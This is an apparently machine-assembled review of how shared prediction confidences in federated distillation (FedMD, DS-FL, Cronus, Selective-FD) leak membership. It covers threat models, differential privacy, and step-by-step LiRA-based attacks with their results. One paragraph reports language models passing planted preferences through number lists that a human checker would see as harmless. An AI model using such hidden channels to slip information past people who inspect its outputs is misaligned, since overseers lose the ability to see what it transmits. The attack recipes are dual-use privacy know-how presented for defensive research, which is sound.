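# Privacy leakage from shared prediction confidences in federated learning, and how perturbation limits membership inference

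## What clients share and what an attacker can see

Federated learning lets several organisations or devices train machine-learning models together without pooling their data. Each participant, called a client, keeps its records on its own machines and trains there, while a central server coordinates the work. In the standard method, FedAvg, the server sends out a model, each client trains it on its own records and returns the changed weights, and the server averages these weights, giving more influence to clients with more data. The clients may be a handful of hospitals or banks, or millions of phones.

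Weight averaging requires every client to transmit a whole model in each round and to run the same architecture, and it works less well when clients hold very different data. Federated distillation addresses the first two problems by exchanging model predictions instead of weights or gradients. It borrows from knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. According to *TallyTrain* (2026), the approach began with Jeong and colleagues, whose clients shared an average prediction for each class, and FedMD then moved the exchange to a small public dataset, a set of inputs that the server and all clients can see. *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (Freire, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies and found that nearly every later method assumes such a dataset. These inputs can be synthetic, and 77% of the studies generated some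 or all of them.

Sharing predictions instead of weights greatly reduces how much each client sends. A client that reports on 5,000 inputs with ten classes sends 50,000 numbers, while even a modest image classifier has millions of weights. The server also never receives the model. But the model was trained on private records, and its predictions carry some trace of those records. Two thirds of the studies that Freire and colleagues reviewed discussed privacy only to a limited extent or not at all.

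### One round of federated distillation

Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, set out the round that the main systems have in common:

1. Each client trains its own model on its private records.
2. The server picks a batch of public inputs. Each client runs its model on them and uploads one vector of class scores per input.
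3. The server combines the clients' vectors for each input into a single vector and sends it back to everyone.
4. Each client trains its model to reproduce the combined vectors on the public inputs. The next round then starts with private training again.

FedMD is one of three systems that recur in the literature on privacy. Li and Wang (2019) tested it with ten participants. Every client first trains to convergence on labelled public data and then trains on its own private records, which in some of the experiments number only three images per class. In each round, the server draws 5,000 public inputs at random, the clients upload logits (the raw scores their models give each class) for those inputs, and the server takes a plain average. Each client then trains towards the average, a step Li and Wang call "digest", and returns to its private records for a few epochs, which they call "revisit".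 This order matters for privacy because each upload comes from a model that has just trained on the private records.

DS-FL needs no labels on the public inputs. In *Distillation-Based Semi-Supervised Federated Learning*, Itahara, Nishio and colleagues (2020) call the values that clients upload "logits", but they are probabilities that sum to one. They were mainly concerned with label skew, the uneven mix of classes across clients. If each client has seen only about two classes, the clients disagree about most inputs and the average is nearly uniform, so they learn little from it. The server therefore sharpens the average, for example turning (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) into (0.844, 0.114, 0.042).

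*Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) focuses more on poisoning, where some clients upload false predictions to damage everyone's models. Clients first train alone, then upload probability vectors for the whole unlabelled public set, which had 10,000 inputs in the experiments. For each input, the server finds the direction in which the clients' vectors disagree most, discards the vectors farthest along it, repeats this, and averages the rest.

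In all three systems, the server receives each client's vectors separately and can identify the sender before combining anything. Averaging or filtering may limit what other clients learn about a participant, but it hides nothing from the server.

### From logits to a hard label

What a client uploads can be more or less detailed. Take a model that sorts photographs of skin lesions into mole, melanoma and carcinoma, and suppose that for one photograph its logits are (6, 3, 1). The softmax function turns them into a confidence vector, the probabilities over classes that the model gives for this input:

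$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$. The result is (0.947, 0.047, 0.006). Softmax removes only the common level of the scores, since logits of (16, 13, 11) give exactly the same vector. Anyone can recover the gaps between the logits by taking logarithms. Li and Wang expected little difference in accuracy between sharing logits and sharing softmax scores, and the two are also close for an attacker.

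Clients often divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. With a temperature of 2, the vector becomes (0.766, 0.171, 0.063), which looks less certain, but a server that knows the temperature can undo the change.

The last reduction keeps only the hard label, which is the top class, "mole". This one does discard a good deal, including the degree of certainty and the order of the runners-up. Logits of (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) give the vector (0.367, 0.332, 0.301), which is close to a blind guess, but the hard label is still "mole". Most attacks rely on the degree of certainty because models tend to be more certain about records they have trained on. Even so, hard labels leak. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that repeatedly alters an input and uses the changes in its label as a substitute for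 the missing confidence. It did about as well as an attack that used the full vector. However, it needs many queries about the same record, which a server can make only if it controls the public inputs.

### What an attacker may want to learn

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. Membership alone can reveal sensitive information. Choquette-Choo and colleagues give the example of a model trained on cancer patients to predict their reaction to a drug. An attacker who establishes that a person's record was in the training set learns that the person has cancer, even though the model does not diagnose anyone. In a federation, the attacker may also learn which client holds the record. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes hospitals that jointly train a model to diagnose COVID-19,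 where tracing a record to one hospital gives a hint of the patient's address. In federated distillation, the server knows which client sent each upload, so if it infers that a record was used to train that client's model, it also learns where the record is held.

In attribute inference, the attacker already knows most of a person's record, say age, sex and a set of blood values, and uses the model's predictions to guess a missing field, such as whether the person is HIV-positive.

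Label distribution inference means estimating what share of a client's private data belongs to each class. These estimates describe the client as a whole, but they can also harm individuals. If an attacker works out that 90% of a clinic's records are of patients diagnosed with hepatitis C, and knows that a neighbour goes there, the attacker can infer that the neighbour very likely has the disease. Shi and colleagues add that an attacker could use the estimates to generate synthetic data resembling the client's own.

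### Who is watching

Bai and colleagues divide attackers on federated learning into insiders (the server and the clients) and outsiders who intercept messages. They also separate attackers who only observe from those who interfere. Applying both distinctions to federated distillation gives four cases.

| Attacker | What it sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server | Every client's predictions on the public inputs, in every round | Follows the protocol and analyses what arrives |
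| Malicious server | The same | Can also return false combined vectors, or different ones to different clients |
| Another client | The public inputs, the combined vectors and its own model | Can also upload false predictions to steer the combination |
| Eavesdropper | Whatever messages it intercepts, in one direction or both | Listens only |

None of these attackers sees weights or gradients. The honest-but-curious server gets the most attention because nothing in its behaviour would reveal the attack. How much it can do depends on whether it can choose the public inputs, and researchers make different assumptions about this. Shi and colleagues let the server choose which public inputs go into each round, and say that this is normal in such systems. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning*, assume a weaker server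 that cannot choose the inputs and knows neither the client's architecture nor the make-up of its data. Their server collects a client's logits over many rounds and uses them to train a copy of the client's model, which worked even when the public data was unrelated to the private data. In FedMD and DS-FL, the server does draw each round's batch, but from a set that everyone already holds. Whether it can add an input of its own, such as the record of a person it suspects is in the private data, depends on who assembled the set.

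A malicious server can do more by interfering with training. In systems that share weights, as Bai and colleagues describe, an attacker can worsen the model's performance on a target record and then check whether a client's training sharply improves it, which happens only if the client holds that record. A server in federated distillation could try something similar by sending false combined vectors, though with less precision.

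Another client normally sees only the combined logits, so it has difficulty telling which client contributed what. This protection depends on the number of clients. With two clients and a plain average, either client can recover the other's logits exactly by doubling the average and subtracting its own. An eavesdropper is the easiest attacker to block, since ordinary encryption of the connection hides the messages from it, but the server can still read them.

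### Differential privacy

Most formal protection in this field rests on differential privacy. Fu, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, give the usual definition. A randomised procedure $A$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in a single record, and for any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

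Adding, removing or changing one person's record may shift the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$, which should be well below one divided by the number of records. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$, the privacy budget, give more privacy. At 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so an observer learns almost nothing about any one record. At 1 it is 2.7. At 8 it is almost 3,000, and the inequality alone rules out very little.

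This version needs someone trustworthy to hold the raw data and add the randomness. The local form does without that person. Each client passes its own message through a random procedure $R$, a local randomiser, before anything leaves its machine. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2020), in *Local Differential Privacy and Its Applications*, state the condition for any two possible inputs $v$ and $v'$:

$$\Pr[R(v) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R(v') \in S]$$

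The two inputs can be entirely different, so the local form is much stricter and requires correspondingly more noise. In federated distillation, the input to $R$ is usually a prediction, so the inequality applies directly to predictions. Its implications for the underlying records require further argument.

Two properties of differential privacy are especially useful in practice. Composition means that privacy budgets add up, so $k$ releases computed from the same data with a budget of $\varepsilon$ each use a total budget of at most $k\varepsilon$. Post-processing means that further computation on a differentially private output can't weaken its guarantee unless it uses the private data again.

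### How to measure an attack

Differential privacy limits what any attacker could do, whereas experiments measure how well particular attackers perform. The older measure for membership inference is balanced accuracy, which is how often the attacker is right when given equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing scores 50%.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* how misleading balanced accuracy can be. They compared an attack that identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest with one that is right about any given user 50.05% of the time. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, but the first seriously harms the users it identifies, while the second is useless.

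Real attacks can also have above-chance average accuracy without reliably identifying members. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier to 92% test accuracy and attacked it with the simplest rule, which labels a record a member if the model's error on it is low. The attack's balanced accuracy was 60%. But of the 1% of records it rated most likely to be members, only 48% were, which is worse than random guessing. The attack was good at recognising non-members, which harms hardly anyone.

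They therefore proposed measuring an attack's true positive rate (TPR), the share of members it finds, at a low, fixed false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it wrongly flags as members. For example, random guessing has a TPR of 1% at 1% FPR. The simple error-based attack found no members at 0.1% FPR.

The false positive rate has to be low because members are usually rare among the people an attacker might check. Suppose an attack finds 10% of members at a 1% false positive rate. With 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, it makes 1,000 correct accusations and 100 wrong ones. If only 1,000 of 100,000 candidates are members, it makes 100 correct accusations and 990 wrong ones, so only about 9% of its accusations are correct. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues prefer rates of 0.1% or lower.

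Their proposal has become the convention. *LeakBoost* (2026), an attack paper, uses the true positive rate at low false positive rates as a main measure and treats the area under the ROC curve, which averages over all false positive rates, as supplementary. This matters when interpreting older results. Chang and colleagues reported that attacks on Cronus fell to nearly random guessing once clients also trained their models to resist membership inference, but they measured this by balanced accuracy, which can be close to 50% even when an attacker is certain about a few people.

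## The view that sharing predictions is safer than sharing weights

Several designers of federated distillation argue that clients gain a good deal of privacy just by sending predictions instead of weights. Li and Wang made this point only in passing. They designed FedMD for organisations, such as hospitals, that want to build their own models and may not want to reveal how those models work. They noted that the server "only requires limited black box access", meaning that it receives a model's outputs but not the model. They did not test FedMD against privacy attacks.

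When Chang and colleagues introduced Cronus, they called sharing parameters "the most naive way of information exchange in collaborative learning" and wrote that sharing predictions "completely eliminates the risk of white-box inference attacks", in which the attacker has access to the model itself. In *Federated Model Distillation with Noise-Free Differential Privacy*, Sun and Lyu (2020) made the same claim for their variant of FedMD.

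The claim is hard to dispute if taken literally, since a server without the weights can't run an attack that needs them. Sun and Lyu conceded that predictions "may still leak the privacy of the local data", so they train each client on only a random sample of its records. The dispute is about how much less an attacker can learn from predictions than from weights.

### What the server no longer gets

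A server that holds a client's weights can run as many records as it likes through the model without the client knowing. It can also compute the gradient for a record it suspects was used in training. The gradient shows how training on that record would change each weight, and it tends to be small if the model has already learned the record. If clients share predictions instead, the server receives only class scores on the public inputs.

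Predictions are also a far smaller upload than weights. ResNet-18, the image classifier that Shi and colleagues gave their clients for CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs in ten classes), has about 11 million weights, about 220 times the 50,000 numbers in a round's predictions. Chang and colleagues describe a "curse of dimensionality", in which larger models leak more through their weights and are harder to defend. Sun and Lyu write that if clients protect their uploads with noise, the privacy loss grows with the number of values they send.

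But a small upload can still reveal a lot about membership, because whether a record was in the training data is a yes-or-no fact. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Shi and colleagues, ten clients split 40,000 training images, about 4,000 each. Each client therefore uploaded about twelve numbers per private record in every round.

Chang and colleagues also drew two arguments from how distillation works. First, the public inputs don't overlap with the private records, so the server learns how a model behaves in general but not how unusually certain it is about the records it trained on. Second, clients never overwrite their models with what the server returns, which gives a malicious server less influence over them. The first argument fails if the server can put a suspected record among the public inputs, as Shi and colleagues allow.

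### Selective-FD

*Selective knowledge sharing for privacy-preserving federated distillation without a good teacher* (Shao, Wu and Zhang, 2024) presents Selective-FD, a method meant to make prediction sharing work when clients hold very different data. Clients can upload either confidence vectors or hard labels, and both the clients and the server withhold some predictions.

Before training, each client builds a filter that estimates how common inputs like a given one are in its own data, compared with a uniform distribution over all possible inputs. If the estimate for a public input falls below a threshold, the client sends no prediction for it, because a model trained only on healthy lungs, for example, can't make a useful prediction about a COVID-19 X-ray. The server averages the predictions it receives, discards any average that is too evenly spread across classes, and returns the rest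 to the clients for distillation.

The filters are meant to improve accuracy, and they help most when label skew is severe. In one test, ten clients each held a single class of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With hard labels, FedMD reached 18.9% accuracy and Selective-FD reached 85.9%. With confidence vectors, FedMD reached 88.7% and Selective-FD 94.7%. On CIFAR-10, FedMD was barely more accurate than guessing with either kind of prediction, while Selective-FD reached about 80% with both. When all clients held the same mix of classes, the methods were nearly equal. In a more realistic test, four simulated hospitals each held one or two of three classes of chest X-ray, and Selective-FD with hard labels beat the best competing method by 19.4%.

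These results matter for privacy because they make hard labels usable, which carry less information than logits. Sun and Lyu found that hard labels were about as accurate as logits, but the clients in that comparison held evenly mixed data. Selective-FD extends the finding to clients with almost no classes in common.

To measure privacy, Shao and colleagues tried to reconstruct private MNIST images. They attacked FedAvg using the model's weights and Selective-FD by querying the model for outputs. They scored the reconstructions by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when a reconstruction is closer to the original. Reconstructions were clearest for FedAvg, worse for Selective-FD with confidence vectors, and worst for Selective-FD with hard labels. However, they tested only one simple dataset, and the difference between FedAvg and Selective-FD may partly reflect the different attacks.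 They also recommended hard labels as protection against membership inference, but did not test that protection.

They also acknowledged that an attacker could still infer a client's label distribution and that the method "cannot guarantee perfect privacy". The client-side filter may even help such an attacker, because a client answers only for inputs resembling its own data, and its missing answers show the server which kinds of data it lacks.

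### Attacks on both systems in one experiment

Chang and colleagues attacked FedAvg and Cronus in the same setting, with four clients and a server that already knew half of the target client's members. The server trained a classifier to tell members from non-members. The server either only observed or interfered by worsening the models' performance on the target records. The table shows the attack's accuracy on a single client's upload, where guessing scores 50%.

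| Dataset | FedAvg, server observes | FedAvg, server interferes | Cronus, server observes | Cronus, server interferes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 77.1% | 84.9% | 54.6% | 54.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 64.8% | 67.3% | 55.6% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.9% | 80.5% | 57.0% | 57.8% |

Interference made the attack on FedAvg stronger on every dataset but hardly helped against Cronus. To interfere with Cronus, the server had to train its own model to do badly on the target records and then send out that model's predictions on the public inputs. This is good evidence that prediction sharing limits a malicious server.

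The columns for a server that only observes are less convincing. To attack Cronus, the server trained a copy of the client's model on the shared predictions and attacked the copy, without ever seeing the client's own prediction for a suspected record. Shi and colleagues later let the server add suspected records to the public inputs. Their attack on Cronus was right 78.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 when clients had similar mixes of classes, close to the 79.9% that Chang and colleagues measured against FedAvg. The two experiments used different networks and numbers of clients, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but much of the gap in the table probably comes from the weakness of the attack on Cronus.

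Clients who share weights can also close some of the gap by training with adversarial regularisation, which penalises a model when a simulated attacker can recognise its members. When Chang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, the observing server's success against FedAvg fell from 79.9% to 59.9%, close to the 57.0% for Cronus without the regularisation. It helped less on Purchase (77.1% to 70.8%) and made no difference on SVHN.

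Shao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning*, compared more methods and gave the attacker more access. The attacker could query the clients' models directly even under prediction sharing, and could also use gradients and internal features under weight sharing. The attack was right 65.5% of the time against FedAvg and 51.8% against FedMD. Reconstructed images were also further from real ones under FedMD.

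But FedMD's models were much less accurate, at 47.5% on test data against 66.8% for FedAvg. The survey's other two methods followed the same pattern:

| Method | What clients send | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Weights | 66.8% | 65.5% |
| FedPAQ | Weight updates rounded to 4 bits | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| FedMD | Predictions | 47.5% | 51.8% |
| FedED | Predictions, used to train a server model | 43.4% | 50.8% |

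The methods that learned more also leaked more, so it is hard to tell how much of FedMD's advantage comes from sending predictions rather than from learning less. The training schedule may also have reduced leakage, since in each round clients took ten training steps on private data and fifty on the public inputs, which left little opportunity to memorise private records.

The advantage looks even smaller in another of the survey's experiments. When clients randomly cropped their training images, a routine way to improve image classifiers, FedAvg's test accuracy rose to 73.2% and the attack's accuracy fell to 53.5%. With the same cropping, FedMD had a test accuracy of 48.7% and an attack accuracy of 50.5%. FedMD's privacy gain was therefore 3 points, while its test accuracy was more than 24 points lower.

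### Comparing figures from different studies

Shi and colleagues compared their own results with those of published attacks and concluded that federated distillation seems to leak less than weight sharing, but that the remaining risk is significant.

| What the attacker infers | When clients share weights | When clients share predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Membership, attacker is the server | 92.1% accuracy, CIFAR-100 | 35.8% of members found at a 1% false positive rate, CIFAR-10 |
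| Membership, attacker is another client | 76.3% accuracy, CIFAR-100 | 67.0% and up to 75% accuracy in two studies, CIFAR-100 |
| Label distribution, attacker is the server | Divergence of 0.01, CIFAR-10 | Divergence of 0.02, CIFAR-10 |

The first row compares results on different datasets. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so models see fewer examples of each class and tend to memorise more, which makes membership easier to infer. The row also mixes measures. The attack that found 35.8% of members had a balanced accuracy of 82.0%, which is much closer to 92.1%.

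The second row comes closest to a fair comparison because the dataset and the type of attacker match, and it shows the smallest advantage for predictions. The strongest attacks are almost equal, at 76.3% against 75%. The experiments differ in their models and training, and probably in how much the attacker knew beforehand, and any of these differences could shift the result by more than a point.

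The Kullback–Leibler divergence in the last row measures how far the attacker's estimate of a client's class mix is from the truth, with zero for a perfect estimate. It depends heavily on label skew. When Shi and colleagues attacked FedMD on CIFAR-10, it was 0.02 with nearly even class mixes and 0.17 with moderately uneven ones. For DS-FL and Cronus with nearly even mixes, it was 0.01, the same as the figure for weight sharing. A difference of 0.01 between two studies therefore means very little.

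### Outputs on random inputs

If the public inputs are the weak point, clients could share predictions on inputs unrelated to anyone's data. Fenoglio, Dominici and colleagues tested this in *Distributed Subliminal Learning* (October 2026). All clients start from the same model and train it on their private data. Each then runs its model on random inputs, which may be pure noise, and uploads only the outputs. The server can regenerate the inputs from an agreed random seed. It trains the shared model to reproduce the clients' outputs and sends it out for the next round.

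On MNIST, twenty clients reached 96.8% accuracy, half a point below FedAvg, while uploading 8.9 times less data. On CIFAR-10, they reached 56.3%, 9.9 points below FedAvg, while uploading 136 times less. FedMD uploaded even less but reached only 40.3%.

The method also works with language models, whose outputs can reveal more than they appear to. Fenoglio and colleagues trained three copies of a model, one to name cat as its favourite animal, one pasta as its favourite food and one maple as its favourite tree. Each copy then wrote 40,000 continuations of random number sequences, so a person checking the uploads would have seen only lists of numbers. When the researchers trained a fresh model on the pooled numbers alone, the share of its answers naming the right favourite rose by an average of 94.6 percentage points.

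Fenoglio and colleagues say that withholding weight updates removes a known route for attacks but "does not constitute a privacy guarantee". They measured accuracy and upload size but not leakage. Their mathematical analysis, though, bears directly on how different outputs and weights really are. Let $\delta_k$ be the change that client $k$'s training made to the shared model's weights, and $p_k$ the client's share in the average. When these changes are small, training the server's model to match the clients' outputs amounts to choosing a change $\delta$ that minimises

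$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k\,(\delta-\delta_k)^{\top} H\,(\delta-\delta_k)$$

where the matrix $H$ records how strongly the outputs on the random inputs respond to each possible change in the weights. The minimum is at the weighted average of the clients' changes, which is what FedAvg computes, apart from any change that leaves those outputs unaffected. A server that applied the same procedure to one client's outputs would recover that client's own update, subject to the same limit.

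So with enough inputs and a shared starting point, sending outputs can come close to sending weights. But a small upload does limit how much the server can learn about the weights. Softmax discards any constant added to all ten logits, so each output can constrain at most nine independent directions of change in the weights. With 5,000 inputs, that is at most 45,000 directions out of about 11 million in a ResNet-18. In FedMD, the clients also choose their own architectures, so the server has no common model to start from. It can still train a model to imitate a client's, as Wan and colleagues did, but the imitation reproduces the client model's behaviour, not its weights.

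The case for sharing predictions is strongest when the server tampers with training or cannot choose the public inputs. It is much weaker when the server can request predictions on a particular person's record. The remaining leakage is harder to estimate because Chang and colleagues and the survey both reported only average accuracy. Neither compared how many members an attacker finds at a low false positive rate when the same clients share weights and when they share predictions.

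## How confidences reveal which records a client trained on

When the server can put a person's record among the public inputs, it receives the client model's confidence on that record. High confidence may mean that the client trained on the record, or only that the record is easy to classify. To tell these apart, an attacker has to estimate how confident the model would have been if it had not trained on the record. Membership inference attacks differ mainly in how they make that estimate.

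### Why models are more confident about their training records

Training changes a classifier's weights to reduce its loss on the training records. For a record $x$ whose true class is $y$, the usual loss is

$$\ell = -\log f(x)_y$$

where $f(x)_y$ is the model's confidence in the true class. Each training step on the record therefore pushes this confidence towards 1, while confidence in an unseen record rises only if it resembles the training records. Large networks can take this very far. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 until it got 100% of its training images right, yet it got only 32.4% of test images right.

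This gap between training and test performance, called overfitting, explains much of the leakage but not all of it. Carlini and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model with 90% test accuracy and a model trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, with 65%. Both had perfect training accuracy, so the ImageNet model had the larger gap, but the CIFAR-10 model was easier to attack at very low false positive rates.

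Confidences reveal membership more clearly for some records than for others. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared each image's loss in models that had trained on it with its loss in models that had not. Typical images had a low loss either way, because the training set contained many others like them. Unusual images had a high loss unless the model had trained on them. A model classifies such a record confidently mainly by memorising it, which is why the confidence reveals its membership. Some theoretical and experimental work suggests that a model may need to memorise some records to reach its best accuracy, so clients may not be able to avoid memorisation without losing accuracy.

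Clients in federated distillation are especially prone to overfitting because each holds only part of the data. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, a client training alone on about 4,000 CIFAR-10 images reached only 54.6% test accuracy, even with nearly balanced classes.

### From loss thresholds to LiRA

Shokri and colleagues introduced membership inference against machine-learning models in 2017. Their attacker trains several shadow models to imitate the target model, using data similar to the target's. The attacker knows which records each shadow model trained on, so it can train a classifier to distinguish predictions on members from predictions on non-members. It then applies this classifier to the target's predictions.

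In 2018, Yeom and colleagues proposed the loss threshold, the error-based rule described earlier. It takes much less computation because it needs no extra models, but it applies the same threshold to every record, however difficult. A low loss is much stronger evidence of membership for an unusual record than for an easy one. In 2019, Sablayrolles and colleagues therefore used shadow models to set a separate threshold for each record.

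Carlini and colleagues built on that idea with the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA. In the full version of the attack, the attacker trains half of the shadow models with the target record and half without it. The attacker then fits a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) to each half's confidences in the target record and calculates which curve better explains the target model's confidence. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that comparing likelihoods in this way is the best possible test at any given false positive rate if the attacker knows the two distributions. LiRA only estimates them, and it uses a single number from each model.

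Carlini and colleagues tested these attacks against the same models:

| Attack | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Yeom) | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Classifier trained on shadow models (Shokri) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Separate threshold for each record (Sablayrolles) | 56.3% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
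| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

The attack with separate thresholds had the worst balanced accuracy of the four attacks but found several times as many members as the two older ones. Adjusting for each record's difficulty matters most when the attacker needs to be nearly certain.

### How offline LiRA scores a record

Full LiRA needs new models for every batch of records that the attacker wants to check. The offline version uses only models that did not train on the target record, called reference models, which the attacker can train in advance. At a 0.1% false positive rate, it found at most 20% fewer members than the full version with the same number of models. It has three steps:

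1. Run each reference model on the target record and convert its confidence $p$ in the true class to $\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
2. Calculate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these scaled confidences.
3. Convert the target model's confidence in the same way and calculate

$$\lambda = \Pr\left[Z \le \phi(p_{\text{target}})\right], \qquad Z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

The score $\lambda$ is the probability that a model not trained on the record would be no more confident than the target model. A score near 1 suggests that the target model was trained on the record.

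The logit scaling is needed because raw confidences cluster near 0 and 1, where a Gaussian fits them badly. Confidences of 0.99 and 0.999 are almost equal, but they scale to 4.6 and 6.9. Carlini and colleagues found that the scaled values roughly follow a Gaussian.

Suppose the reference models' scaled confidences in a patient's record have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A scaled value of 1 corresponds to a confidence of 0.73, so models that never trained on this record are usually fairly sure of the right class. If the client's model gives a confidence of 0.97, this scales to 3.48, which is 2.48 standard deviations above the mean, and the score is about 0.99. A confidence of 0.80 scales to 1.39, only 0.39 standard deviations above the mean. The score is then about 0.65, which means that more than a third of models that never trained on the record would be at least that confident.

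If the Gaussian is accurate, an attacker who accuses only when the score exceeds 0.99 will wrongly accuse 1% of non-members. For this record, a score above 0.99 requires a confidence above about 0.965. The confidence cut-off differs from record to record. If the reference models had a mean of 3 on an easier record, with the same standard deviation, a confidence of 0.97 would score only 0.68.

### Two ways for the server to get reference models

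The server in federated distillation has the target model's confidence but may have no suitable reference models. Training them normally requires labelled data similar to the client's, and the public inputs may be unlabelled or have a different mix of classes. When Shi and colleagues trained reference models on data distributed differently from the target's, the gap in confidence between target and reference models no longer separated members from non-members. They devised two versions of offline LiRA to address this.

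Co-op LiRA uses the other clients as reference models:

1. The server adds the target record to the round's public inputs, and every client returns its prediction for it.
2. The server estimates each client's mix of classes from its predictions.
3. It keeps as reference models only the clients whose estimated mix is close to the target client's, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.1.
4. It fits a Gaussian to these clients' scaled confidences in the record and scores the target client's confidence against it.

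The attack takes very little computation because the server trains no models. It assumes that no other client holds the target record, since that client's model would also be unusually confident on it. It also has few reference models. With nine clients, the estimate of the standard deviation is typically off by about a quarter, which matters when the attacker wants very few false positives. If label skew leaves no clients similar to the target client, the attack fails. *FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses the other clients in federated learning with shared weights, where earlier attacks had mostly examined only the target client's updates.

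Distillation-based LiRA creates reference models from the target client's own predictions:

1. The server adds the target record to the public inputs and collects the client's predictions on all of them.
2. It draws a random 80% of the public inputs, leaving out any target records, and trains a new model to reproduce the client's predictions on them.
3. It repeats this with new random draws until it has 32 models.
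4. It runs these models on the target record, fits a Gaussian to their scaled confidences and scores the client's confidence against it.

The copies learn how the client's model generally behaves without training on the target record. If the client didn't train on that record either, the copies' confidence on it is usually close to the client's. For some records the client did train on, its model is much more confident than the copies, because part of its confidence comes from memorising the record, and the public inputs don't convey that part well. The copies also learn the client's bias towards common classes, so the server doesn't need to know the client's data distribution beforehand.

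### Results on three systems

Shi and colleagues tested both attacks with ten clients on FedMD, DS-FL and Cronus. They used four fifths of each dataset as private training data and the rest as public inputs, with test images as non-members. Each client trained on its private data for 20 epochs before its first upload, which the server attacked. The table shows the share of members that distillation-based LiRA found in DS-FL at a 1% false positive rate, where random guessing would find 1%. The column headings give the Dirichlet parameter that sets the label skew.

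| Private data | Nearly even classes (10) | Moderate skew (1) | Strong skew (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.76% | 29.28% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as public inputs | 34.61% | 25.94% | 11.34% |
| CINIC-10 (a larger set of similar photographs) | 17.32% | 13.94% | 6.81% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 5.91% | 5.64% | 5.04% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 1.85% | 1.71% | 1.39% |

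On CIFAR-10 with evenly distributed classes, the attack identified about 36% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%, and 19.42% at a rate of 0.1%. If 1,000 of 100,000 candidate records were members, the server would flag about 358 members and 990 non-members at the 1% rate, so about 27% of the flagged records would be members. At the 0.1% rate, it would flag about 194 members and 99 non-members, so about 66% would be members.

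The attack barely worked on Fashion-MNIST. Its images are simple and similar to one another, so a model can probably classify most of them without memorising any. Clients whose data was spread almost evenly across classes reached 78.8% test accuracy when training alone, compared with 54.6% on CIFAR-10.

Label skew weakened the attack on every dataset. A client whose records are mostly cats has a model that is confident about almost any cat, whether or not the client trained on it, so confidence reveals less about membership. Such a client is safer from membership inference, but a very uneven mix of classes is itself sensitive information.

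The three systems also differed, and the differences depended on the attack. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with nearly even classes, again as the share of members found at a 1% false positive rate:

| System | Co-op LiRA | Distillation-based LiRA |
|---|---|---|
| FedMD | 22.15% | 20.94% |
| DS-FL | 21.96% | 35.76% |
| Cronus | 20.35% | 32.69% |

FedMD leaked least under distillation-based LiRA because its clients begin by training on the labelled public inputs, including the target records that the server has added. Their models have therefore trained on members and non-members alike. This did not weaken Co-op LiRA, probably because the other clients had trained on the same added records, which raises the reference confidences too. The protection also requires labelled public inputs, since clients can't do this initial training without labels.

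Shi and colleagues attributed the gap between Cronus and DS-FL to Cronus clients uploading probabilities instead of raw logits, which makes it harder for the server to train close copies. But probabilities and logits carry nearly the same information, and DS-FL clients also upload probabilities in the original design. The gap may therefore reflect how the server trained its copies more than how much information the uploads contain, and a better training procedure might close it.

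More public inputs made the server's attack more effective because they gave it more data for training its copies. For DS-FL on CIFAR-10 with moderate skew, the share of members found at a 1% false positive rate rose from 29.28% with 5,000 inputs to 31.84% with 7,500 and 32.01% with 10,000. More private training also increased leakage. In a separate test with the same system and skew, the attack found 8.10% of members when clients trained for two local epochs per round, 14.64% with four and 15.43% with six.

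Distillation-based LiRA worked best in the early rounds. As training continued, clients learned from one another's predictions and overfitted less, and the attack weakened before levelling off. Co-op LiRA stayed about equally effective because every client trains on its own private records again before each upload. Training with DP-SGD weakens co-op LiRA considerably but reduces accuracy. Clients can reduce the leakage, but not eliminate it, by withholding predictions on their own records.

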